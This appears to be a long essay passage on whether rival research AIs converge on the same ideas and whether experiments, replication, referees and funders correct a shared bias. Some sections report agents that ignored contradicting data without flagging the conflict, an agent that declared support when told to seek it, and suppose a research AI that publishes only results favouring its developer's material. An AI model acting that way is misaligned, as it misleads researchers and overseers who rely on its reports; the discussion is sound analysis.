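*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. When several models wrote video comments and paragraphs on set topics, texts by different models were significantly less alike than texts by the same model, which the paper gives as a reason to combine providers. The two findings are compatible because a difference can be statistically significant but small.

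The hypotheses may be similar partly because the instructions asked for one grounded in a gap or open question in the paper, and authors often name only a few of these. A dozen scientists given the same instructions might also propose similar hypotheses. The models also had the whole paper in their input, so the test can't separate what they learned in training from what they had just read.

### How models frame a gap

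Similarity in meaning mixes topic, wording and framing. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined framing more directly. They started from 11,683 published papers, some from three machine-learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, a journal covering the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model summarised the central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that the idea probably grew out of. Nine models from five developers then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed their own ideas.

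OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the nine models, sorted every idea by the kind of gap that motivated it. The seven kinds included contradictory findings, a missing explanation, a shortage of evidence, and unconnected literatures. Unconnected literatures motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was also more common among the models, as the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of their ideas compared with 5.1% of human ideas.

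These rates imply a lot of overlap between competitors. Two people choosing a kind of gap independently at the human rate would both choose unconnected literatures about 1.5% of the time (0.121²). Two models choosing independently at the lowest of the nine rates would both do so 22% of the time.

The setup probably exaggerates the difference. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages them to propose a connection. The human authors had no such prompt and may have started from a strange measurement or a new instrument. A model reconstructed their list of earlier works afterwards from the finished paper. Repeating the test with a prompt that only asks for a research idea would show how much the instruction matters. The labels seem sound, since two of the study's authors checked a sample of 150 papers and mostly agreed with them.

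The models' ideas were not generally vague or badly thought out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies a limiting factor. A researcher reading a single proposal would have little reason to suspect that the same model frames about half of all problems the same way.

### Proposals compared with what people went on to publish

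In a larger study, *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the team compared with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. A language model summarised each proposal and paper in five parts, including the problem, motivation and approach, and judged whether the parts matched. Unusual matches counted more than common ones.

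On average, the proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers 18% as much as those papers matched one another. For the choice of literature to cite, the figure was 26%. The agents found the problems and motivations of human research much more often than its concrete approaches. Proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst in blind expert reviews, so the agents were probably not finding many good directions that people had overlooked.

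Models can differ from people without resembling one another, and Zhong and colleagues measured variety among one model's proposals, not between rival models. Their results do show that this variety depends strongly on what an agent knows. When agents using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were given little beyond a definition of the field of machine-learning systems, about 83% of the content of their proposals, weighted by rarity, also appeared in another proposal from the same group, compared with 15% for human papers. The figure fell to 47% when the team assigned topics and let the agents read one another's earlier work. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same arrangement, it was 19%, almost the human level.

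Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, also found that more specific input produces more varied ideas. They had Claude Haiku suggest one project for each of 24 AI researchers, based only on the researcher's biography and paper titles. The suggestions fell into 22 groups, and both of the repeated ideas concerned uncertainty in medical image analysis. In a test with 95 researchers, the team used fuller profiles and a selection step that avoided repeats. The average similarity between each suggestion and the one most like it fell from 0.704 to 0.608.

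Every model in the hypothesis test received the same text, so a laboratory that gives a model its own measurements and failed attempts should get advice that is less standard than the test would suggest. An autonomous research AI that starts from a general request and the public literature works under conditions closer to those of the test.

### Variety in methods

Models from competing companies can also differ considerably in how they do a study. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which 73 research teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each do the whole analysis 20 times.

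Codex ran about 18 statistical models per attempt, close to the human average of 16, and Claude Code ran about 53. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its attempts and never used logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its attempts. No analysis by either agent exactly matched a human one, but the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human range. On one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy, both agents differed from the human researchers in the same direction. The team thinks both built the scale from a more uniform set of survey items than the humans did.

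This is good evidence against the idea that AI analysis converges on a single standard method. It is weaker evidence about framing or priorities, because people gave the agents the hypothesis and the data. Despite the variety in methods, the agents' conclusions could still be swayed by instructions. When the team told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 90% of its attempts, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed.

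### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The hypothesis test took its name and much of its method from *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study of everyday requests to chatbots. The study used 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model. Its main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers also shared exact phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

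The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. According to the study, the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined these claims, partly using answers the original team had shared. They had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used anything to do with weaving. The answers had one dominant image and many rare ones. This corrects the original account but doesn't make the models look more varied, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the concentration. They note that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that people have compared it to a river since antiquity.

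Their more serious criticism is that the original study's only baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two relevant answers to the same request will score far higher, whoever writes them, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, the level the original study had used as a sign of convergence.

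In the original data, two to three times as many pairs passed 0.8 (61.2%), even with settings meant to encourage variety. Some convergence therefore remains after the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have disproved one. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but excluded the answers because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

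Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used a different baseline. From 51,240 stories by five models, Payam compared pairs that two models wrote from the same prompt with pairs they wrote from different but closely related prompts. On 213 features of plot, character and narration, the distance between stories was about 41% smaller when the prompt was identical. This baseline removes the effect of a shared general subject, but not the effect of the particular events and characters a prompt sets. Two human novelists would also write more similar stories from the same prompt than from related ones. Without human stories for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 41% is due to the models.

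### Which criticisms apply to the hypotheses

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the hypothesis test. Bisht and colleagues used 102 papers rather than one vivid example, and they never claimed that the hypotheses fell into two groups. Their comparison of one model with several is also more informative than a fixed threshold.

The baseline problem does apply here, because the test's only low reference point is the similarity between hypotheses about different papers, 0.39 for materials and 0.30 for biology. Nobody has measured the similarity of two clearly different hypotheses about the same paper, and the interpretation depends heavily on that number. On the materials papers, changing companies lowers the similarity from 0.72 to 0.64. If different hypotheses about one paper typically scored 0.39, that drop would be about a quarter of the drop to a different hypothesis. If they scored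 0.60, it would be two-thirds.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding model as Bisht and colleagues, but their figure of 0.70 comes from chatbot requests and may be wrong for research hypotheses. It still shows how a shared subject could lower the Vendi score. If ten hypotheses expressed ten different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.70 because of their common subject, the score would be only about 3.2, compared with the 3.6 that ten models together scored.

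Neither test includes a human comparison group, though one would be fairly easy to arrange for the hypotheses. Ten specialists could read each of 20 papers and each write one hypothesis per paper under the same instructions, without using AI. A second group could then judge which hypotheses, human and machine, express the same idea, so that the result wouldn't depend on an embedding model.

### One-word answers from models and people

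*The One-Word Census* includes a human comparison and counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. Tapan Parikh asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and to pick any word. Each model answered each of the 96 requests eight times. For 28 of the requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

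Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with older data on what American students named first. In 18 of them, the most common answer had a larger share among the models than among the students, averaging 69% against 36%. Oak, for example, made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students'. Counting only each model's most frequent answer made little difference, so the result doesn't come from models repeating themselves.

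The two groups had slightly different tasks, since the students were writing long lists, and the data are about 20 years old. Naming a tree also involves no scientific judgement. But this is the clearest evidence that, when many options are equally good, models from competing companies favour the same one more than people do. A research AI faces a similar choice when several battery projects look about equally promising.

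### What competing models read

The human literature that rival models all train on is an obvious source of similarity between them. Bisht and colleagues note that two families of solid electrolyte dominate the published work, and they expect models to keep recommending those two. Papers also omit failures and practical knowledge, such as the unwritten adjustments that a recipe needs. Every developer's corpus has the same gaps, so competing models may all recommend a material that experienced chemists have given up on.

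People's choices of topic may be narrowing that literature further. In the study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as others, and AI adoption was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists and with the small contraction in topics. Bisht and colleagues link the contraction to machine learning's need for large amounts of data and a quantity to optimise. A chemist who wants to use these tools has a reason to study conductivity rather than ease of manufacture, because conductivity is easier to express as a number. Even if a human writes the whole paper, it could still push models trained on it towards conductivity.

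Word frequency in shared training text doesn't fully explain why models give the same answers. Parikh found that the models' favourite answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 cases. If models had picked among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrots made up 92% of the vegetables the models named. The models may have learned a subtler pattern from the same texts, such as which vegetable people use as an example when they explain what a vegetable is.

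### Likeness before post-training

The common training objective may also make rival models alike. Two models that predict the same corpus well must assign similar probabilities to the next piece of text, even if their developers never communicate. If so, base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training, should have similar preferences.

Fortier and colleagues looked for such preferences in three base models, Meta's Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so they gave each one the start of a sentence to complete as a metaphor. With no other guidance, the completions varied, and Llama compared time to things like a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, as a chatbot might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of completions. OLMo compared it to a thief in 85%,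 and Qwen did the same in 76%.

All three models most often used the same metaphors for two of the other four topics, comparing doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. They differed on nostalgia and partly on hope. Much of the similarity therefore seems to exist before any company trains its model how to behave, though the evidence comes from metaphors and fairly small models.

A base model may already have seen a lot of machine-written text, so tests on base models do not rule out such text as a cause of the similarity. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining corpora, but they suggest that Qwen3 may have converged more readily because it had seen more chatbot-style text. The released base version of OLMo 3 had presumably also been through the later training stage in which more than half the text was synthetic. The same test on a model trained only on text from before November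 2022 would be more informative.

### What post-training adds

Post-training makes these preferences much stronger. Parikh tested versions of OLMo 3.1 that its developers had saved after each stage of training. The base version gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after the first stage of post-training, fine-tuning on example answers, and the later stages raised it only to 57%.

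Part of the jump comes from learning to answer a question at all. To allow for this, Parikh looked at the probabilities the base version gave to the leading answers. The base version already ranked the group's favourite first in 68% of the categories. Fine-tuning did not raise that share, and mostly made the model more likely to give the answer it already ranked highest.

Bisht and colleagues emphasise preference optimisation more, the stage that trains a model towards answers people rate highly. It could reduce variety in science if the raters share the views of the published literature. But their experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show which training stage caused the convergence. The evidence from saved versions suggests that most of it appears earlier.

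Fine-tuning can do more than strengthen a model's existing favourites. The base version of OLMo 3.1 never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned version chose it in 27 of 198. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in one part of the data a made-up random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. The model may have learned it there, although its presence there doesn't prove this.

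If competing research AIs are too similar, developers might also be able to reduce the similarity through changes after pretraining, whatever made the base models alike. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share a base but received different later training. The earlier version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories and the later one in only 7, and their most common answers differed in 40 categories. Users also have some control through prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to reject the answer other models would give, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

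### Distillation as a rival explanation

If developers B and C both train their models on answers from developer A's model, all three models will resemble one another, much as they would if they had all learned from the same literature.

The pattern of similarities between models might show whether they come from distillation or from training on the same text. A distilled model should resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models, and it should share the teacher's odd answers as well as its common ones. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models were unusually similar to models from other companies. This could be because other developers trained on GPT and Qwen answers, because GPT and Qwen give the most typical answers, or because the web contains a lot of text they wrote.

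Parikh checked all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers. After adjusting for how often each model avoided popular answers and how far it strayed from them, Parikh found no pair that stood out. When Parikh pooled the pairs, models from the same family did share rare answers. One-word answers give little information about any one pair, so the test could easily have missed distillation between particular competitors.

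A better test would use problems whose solutions can take many equally good forms, and check whether a suspected student model reproduces its teacher's arbitrary choices. It would need a third model for comparison, trained on a similar corpus but without access to the teacher. Even if the student closely matched the teacher, researchers couldn't tell without developers' training records whether it had learned from the teacher directly or from the teacher's text on the web.

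### What is known about machine-written papers as a cause

*Artificial Hivemind* mentions shared data sources and contamination by synthetic data as possible explanations for the similarity between models, but tests neither. None of the other studies described here separates the effect of machine-written papers from other causes, and apparently no published experiment has.

Changes over time are weak evidence about the cause. If machine-written text were the main cause, models should have grown steadily more alike since 2022 as it spread. Parikh measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers. A drop of one bit means the answers are twice as likely among the other models. OpenAI's models went from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's, xAI's and Alibaba's also became less surprising. Anthropic's did so at first and then partly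 reversed. Once Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large with large, there was no clear overall trend. Developers changed their post-training over the same years, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

Comparing fields is no more conclusive at present. The hypotheses from different companies were more alike for the biology papers than for the materials papers. Yet the earlier estimates found more machine-drafted text in computer science, where the materials workshop partly belongs, than in leading biology journals. This is evidence against machine-written papers as the main cause of the similarity, but the two collections also differ in many other ways that could explain the result, including how narrow their subjects are.

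### An experiment to isolate the cause

Researchers could test whether machine-written papers make research AIs think more alike by training otherwise identical models, some with those papers and others with human accounts of the same studies in their place.

The experiment could work as follows.

1. Pretrain four small base models to stand for four developers. Give them a common public corpus and some private text each, all from before November 2022.
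2. Choose several thousand later studies in one field, each with a paper that people wrote without AI. Have several language models draft a second paper on each study from the data and the researchers' notes, without seeing the human paper.
3. Make two copies of each base model. Continue training one on the human papers and the other on a mixture in which machine drafts replace some of them.
4. Give all eight models the same post-training, using examples written by people so that no model learns directly from another.
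5. With search switched off, have each model choose repeatedly from a list of projects and say what it considers the main obstacle in the field.

The experiment would compare how often models of different "developers" choose the same project in the groups with and without machine drafts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the models match 38% of the time with the drafts and 33% without them, while human researchers match 14% of the time. The models with drafts match 24 percentage points more often than people, and the drafts account for 5 of those points, or about a fifth. The rest would come from causes that both groups share. This calculation would measure the part of the fourth premise that existing studies have not settled.

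The team would need to repeat each training run with different random starting weights and vary the share of machine-written drafts. Replacing all the human papers with drafts would be unrealistic but useful, because if even that did not make the systems more alike, a share of 15% would be unlikely to matter. An effect that appeared only above 50% would be of little concern for now.

Models of the size that Tice and colleagues pretrained would keep the cost manageable. They may write poor research proposals, but they can probably choose from a list. Human judges could classify the obstacles in the models' answers without knowing which group each model came from.

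The design would miss how AI-drafted papers influence what scientists write unaided, because those scientists' papers would count as human and both groups of models would train on them. Using human papers from before 2022 would avoid the problem, but the base models' training data would then have to end even earlier, so that the studies were new to the models.

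## Whether experiments, replication and cleaner data would correct a shared bias

The fifth premise is that no later step removes a bias that rival AIs share. This is doubtful when the bias produces false answers, because experiments often expose them. It is more plausible when the bias leaves some questions neglected, because errors can go unnoticed if nobody runs the studies that would reveal them.

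### False answers and neglected questions

Bisht and colleagues expect research AIs to keep recommending two families of electrolyte, LLZO (a ceramic oxide of lithium, lanthanum and zirconium) and NASICON (a group of ceramics based mainly on phosphates). They have not tested this expectation. If it is right, the AIs might also agree on something false, such as a conductivity for a new LLZO composition that is twice the real value. Or everything the AIs claim about LLZO might be correct, and the problem would be that they never suggest anything else.

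Such neglect has happened in battery research. In the 1930s, chemists reported the conductivity of lithium halides, which are compounds of lithium with elements such as chlorine and bromine. According to *Unveiling the Electrolyte and Solid Electrolyte Interphase in Sodium Ion Batteries*, researchers then largely overlooked halides until 2018 because the known ones conducted poorly at room temperature. That year, Asano and colleagues found two that conducted much better. *Metal Battery Anode* gives their conductivities as 0.51 and 1.7 millisiemens per centimetre and credits the discovery with opening a new era of halide research.

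Researchers neglected halides without AI's influence. They could have done so without believing anything false, since the halides they had tested did conduct poorly. Repeating those measurements would only have confirmed this, and the neglect ended because somebody made different halides.

| Check | AIs overstate LLZO's conductivity | AIs never suggest halides |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Catches faulty mathematics, not faulty measurements | No help |
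| Laboratory experiment | Catches it, if the measurement is careful | Helps only if someone makes a halide |
| Replication by a rival's AI | Catches it, if the AI obtains new measurements | No help, because it repeats the same study |
| Human referees | Sometimes catch it | Help if a referee happens to know halides |
| Funders | Rarely catch it | Help if they reserve money for other materials |
| Markets | Catch it when the batteries disappoint | Help if a company expects to profit from halides |

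### What a laboratory can settle

A proof checker could confirm that a formula for ion transport follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe LLZO. Someone has to make the material and measure it to check that, and the result may be hard to interpret. *Understanding Interphases and Interfaces of Battery Materials at the Nanoscale* cites studies in which laboratories tested identical sulphur-based electrolytes and reported widely different performance. *Solid electrolytes for practical all-solid-state lithium batteries* lists many possible reasons, including the density of the sample, the size of its grains, the temperature, and how researchers fit the data. If a laboratory measures half the conductivity that an AI predicted, the AI may be wrong or the pellet may be porous, so researchers who already believe the prediction can plausibly blame the pellet.

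Predictions also far outnumber experiments. Bisht and colleagues note that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time the work appeared. To address slow experiments and fragmented data, *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) proposes automated laboratories that feed each result into the next prediction.

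### Whether research AIs follow the evidence

An experiment corrects an AI only if the AI changes its conclusion when the results contradict it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with agents built on recent Claude and GPT models. They chose 18 biology questions, each with a dataset that contained the answer, and then edited the data to support a different answer. Without seeing any data, the Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly. When given the edited data, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

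For ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The Claude agents then followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could evidently read the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have stopped them from following it. Relying on prior knowledge can be sensible, as when a chemist who measures an absurdly high conductivity for LLZO suspects the instrument. But in most runs that kept the original answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict, so a reader would not learn that the data contradicted the answer.

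Older models did badly in a broader test. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas. In 68% of the reasoning records, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 26% they revised a belief after a refutation. A language model labelled the steps in those records, so the percentages may not be exact.

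*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a way to track whether evidence changes an AI agent's beliefs. The agent records its confidence in each hypothesis before and after every piece of evidence. Evidence overturned some hypotheses, but none that started with a probability above 0.7, possibly because those were true. Giving the agent a few false hypotheses with high starting probabilities would show whether it can give one up.

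*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI can also handle evidence correctly and still miss the real explanation if it compares only the hypotheses it already has. Suppose an AI considers two causes of a battery's failure and initially gives each a 50% probability. The test result had a probability of 0.2% under one cause and 0.1% under the other. Bayes' rule gives 67% and 33%, even though the result was very unlikely under both and a third cause is probably responsible. Rival AIs that considered only the same two causes would also report 67%.

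### Replication by another developer's AI

Developer B's AI can catch a coding mistake by reanalysing developer A's data, and it can also catch a bad sample if it has a laboratory make and measure a fresh one. If it only reads A's paper and similar ones, its agreement adds little evidence. Chauhan uses the term "replication laundering" for a claim that passes from one AI's paper into another's and comes back as a confirmation without any new experiment. Nobody has documented a full case, but anyone checking a replication can ask what new measurement it contains.

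AIs also cannot yet replicate research dependably on their own. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to papers leaving out details that a replicator must infer, while most AI training uses fully specified problems. An AI that fills in those details with whatever is usual in the literature could bring a shared bias into the replication.

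AI judges have a similar weakness. Zhang and Li asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI to grade the runs on reversed data. A run that followed the data outscored one that ignored it in only about one comparison in ten. The judges had the original answer key, so they graded against the accepted answer. When Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, the figure rose above seven in ten.

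### Referees and funders

Human referees can challenge a doubtful conductivity value, especially if they see more than the paper. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which access to code, logs and run records raised audit accuracy from 55% to 82%. Referees who leave the work to a chatbot may add very little. Chauhan cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the retractions or concerns. Even careful referees see only the studies that people submit.

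Funders are better placed to notice a neglected question, because they can compare hundreds of proposals. The evidence so far suggests that they don't always use this advantage. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined confidential proposals from two American universities and public awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Among proposals by the same investigator, those with more AI-written text were closer in content to what the agency had recently funded. NSF awards with high AI use ranked about 5 percentile points closer to the conventional end than those with low use, and the difference for NIH awards was about 4 points.

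At NIH, the same increase in AI use was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher, while NSF showed no clear difference. The similarity is probably not just stylistic, because having a model rewrite old abstracts barely changed the measure. Still, investigators may use AI mainly for their safer proposals. To counter the tendency, a funder could reserve part of each battery programme for materials outside the leading families.

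### The case for optimism

The history of halides can also support a more hopeful view, because decades of neglect ended when one group made two good materials. Only one AI or one stubborn chemist has to propose halides, and AI makes it easier for that chemist to try them.

Research AIs can also learn chemistry from measurements, simulations and laboratory records, which, unlike papers, have no introduction describing the main obstacle. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. If AIs increasingly learn from such data, machine-written prose should influence them less.

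People also choose many of the research problems. A battery manufacturer whose electrolyte cracks on the production line will ask about cracking, even if an AI would have picked a different topic.

Competition gives developers a reason to differ. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who earn less when others make the same thing. As an illustration, suppose two companies each choose between LLZO, where a success is worth 10, and halides, where a success is worth 6, and they split the value if they choose the same one. If one company has chosen LLZO, the other would earn 5 from LLZO but 6 from halides, so it chooses halides.

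If halides are worth only 4, both companies stay with LLZO and earn 5 each, for a total of 10, although separate projects would have earned 14. Raghavan proves more generally that stronger competition produces more variety, but less than would be best overall. He also had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it, and found that the best model to use depended on the number of players.

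This optimistic case is strong for false answers that a measurement or a customer will eventually expose. For neglected questions, it depends on somebody recognising their value. If both companies' AIs rate the value of halides at 4 when it is really 8, neither company sees the opportunity. Experimental data are also skewed towards topics people already study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), the study of 41.3 million papers, found that AI-assisted research moves towards the areas richest in data. An AI that learns from ten thousand measurements of LLZO and a dozen of halides avoids the influence of the literature's wording but still inherits its emphasis on LLZO.

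### A research AI with priorities of its own

The bias in the examples so far was unintentional. Suppose instead that developer A's research AI favours LLZO for reasons unrelated to making better batteries. A might own patents on LLZO, or the AI might have acquired the preference in training without anyone at A noticing. The AI runs thousands of sound experiments but publishes only those in which LLZO does well. If A writes most of the shared literature, it can shift its rivals' research priorities towards its own, as in the earlier example of a dominant publisher.

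People can be misled even if no paper contains a false result. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a strategy that the tobacco industry used. Scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real results but only those that make the old treatment look better. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that the old one was.

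Small studies make it easy to find results that are true but misleading. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a study of ten patients has a 26% chance of recording fewer than five successes. With 100 patients, the chance of fewer than 50 successes is about 13%, and with 1,000 patients, the chance of fewer than 500 is under 0.1%. An AI that can run thousands of small experiments will therefore have plenty of misleading results to choose from. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes technology companies already publishing selected true findings. Outsiders can't tell whether a reported success was the company's first attempt or just the first that worked.

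A developer could also shift research priorities without misleading anyone about a material. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported his work because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking. Excellent papers on LLZO could draw attention away from halides in the same way.

Rivals that trained on A's papers would still notice some of this. If they tested an LLZO composition themselves, they would find out whether it performed as well as A's papers implied. If they knew which papers came from A, they could compare A's results with everyone else's, and a success rate of 95% against 60% elsewhere would look suspicious. They would be much less likely to notice that A had left out experiments or that halides were missing. An AI that had absorbed A's preference might even regard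 A's choice of topics as good judgement. Screening the papers for harmful content might not help, since Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

There is no documented case of a research AI misleading rival developers through its papers. Rival developers are in a better position than the simulated policy makers because they can run experiments. Policy makers who heard from more scientists were harder to mislead, which is a reason for developers to keep plenty of other people's papers and data in their training corpora.

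### Labels, archives and disclosure

A provenance label would record which model drafted a paper and which parts people wrote. Developers could then limit how much of a corpus comes from one rival's AI. Labeling takes honest authors little effort, but there is no reliable way to catch dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues describe an audit of 969 submissions to the NeurIPS conference in which a detector gave 28.2% its highest AI score when applied to whole documents. When it was applied to 100 words at a time, 12.7% of submissions had high-confidence detections.

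If developers removed all the labelled papers, they would lose sound results. A halide's measured conductivity is just as useful if a model wrote the introduction. It would make more sense to keep the data and methods and give less weight to the machine-drafted framing, though nobody seems to have tested this on research AIs.

Researchers can use archives of text from before late 2022 as a nearly clean sample for experiments, and developers can mix them into later corpora as a stable body of human writing. The archives are fairly cheap because the text already exists. However, they also preserve human researchers' neglect of some subjects. A model trained on an archive that ended in 2017 would still have learned the bias against halides, even though the archive would contain almost no machine-written papers.

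Chauhan proposes making corpora easier to inspect by having venues require a "training corpus card" with any paper an AI helped to produce. The card would list the AI's sources, the share of null results among them, the treatment of retracted papers, and whether the AI's own reports can be added to its corpus. Filling in a card takes little work, but companies treat this information as a trade secret, and their existing disclosures are vague. A card would help readers judge whether two AIs that agree had learned from the same papers, but it wouldn't correct any bias.

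### Recording failures and plans

Null-result databases address false answers more directly. In the mathematical model of *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016), the more negative results scientists publish, the fewer false claims become accepted as fact. The main drawback is that laboratories must spend time writing up failures for little credit. Such a database could also make neglect worse if its entries were too brief. The early halides would have appeared in it as failures, and an AI might have concluded that the whole family was hopeless. Each entry therefore needs to give the exact composition and conditions, so that an AI can see how little of the family people have tried.

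Bisht and colleagues propose that research AIs register every hypothesis in a public repository before testing it. Software can do this automatically. The register would reveal selective publication, because readers could see that A's AI had tested 1,000 samples and reported 50. It would also be one of the few ways to spot neglected areas of research. If 80% of registered electrolyte hypotheses concerned LLZO and NASICON, a funder could act on that. Companies will be reluctant to show competitors their plans, though publishing entries after a delay might help. Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to comply would be hard, and a developer with something to hide could run tests without registering them.

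### Making the systems differ

Developers could train on different corpora. This would address the source of shared bias, but a developer that leaves out good papers will probably get a worse model, and no company has much reason to go first. Adding different private laboratory data would be easier than removing public papers. Hodel and West's small models kept their performance longer when several trained on different text, but nobody has shown that different corpora make research AIs choose different questions. Switching companies produced a small gain in the hypothesis hivemind test, but this is weak evidence about the effect of different corpora because those companies' corpora probably overlap heavily.

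Prompting for variety loses very little by comparison. Xu and colleagues chose project ideas for a whole group to avoid repeats, instead of giving each researcher the best-fitting idea, and kept 99.9% of the score for how well the ideas suited the researchers. A language model assigned that score. The method also needs one organiser who can see everybody's suggestions. A funder or a university could do this, but competing developers normally can't.

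Bisht and colleagues also suggest changing post-training so that a model reproduces the full range of its raters' preferences instead of their consensus. That could help if the raters include chemists who work on unfashionable materials. But many unusual ideas are bad, as the expert reviews in Zhong and colleagues' study suggested. A laboratory could still reserve a tenth of its experiments for materials that its AI ranks low, and check from time to time whether the ranking is reliable.
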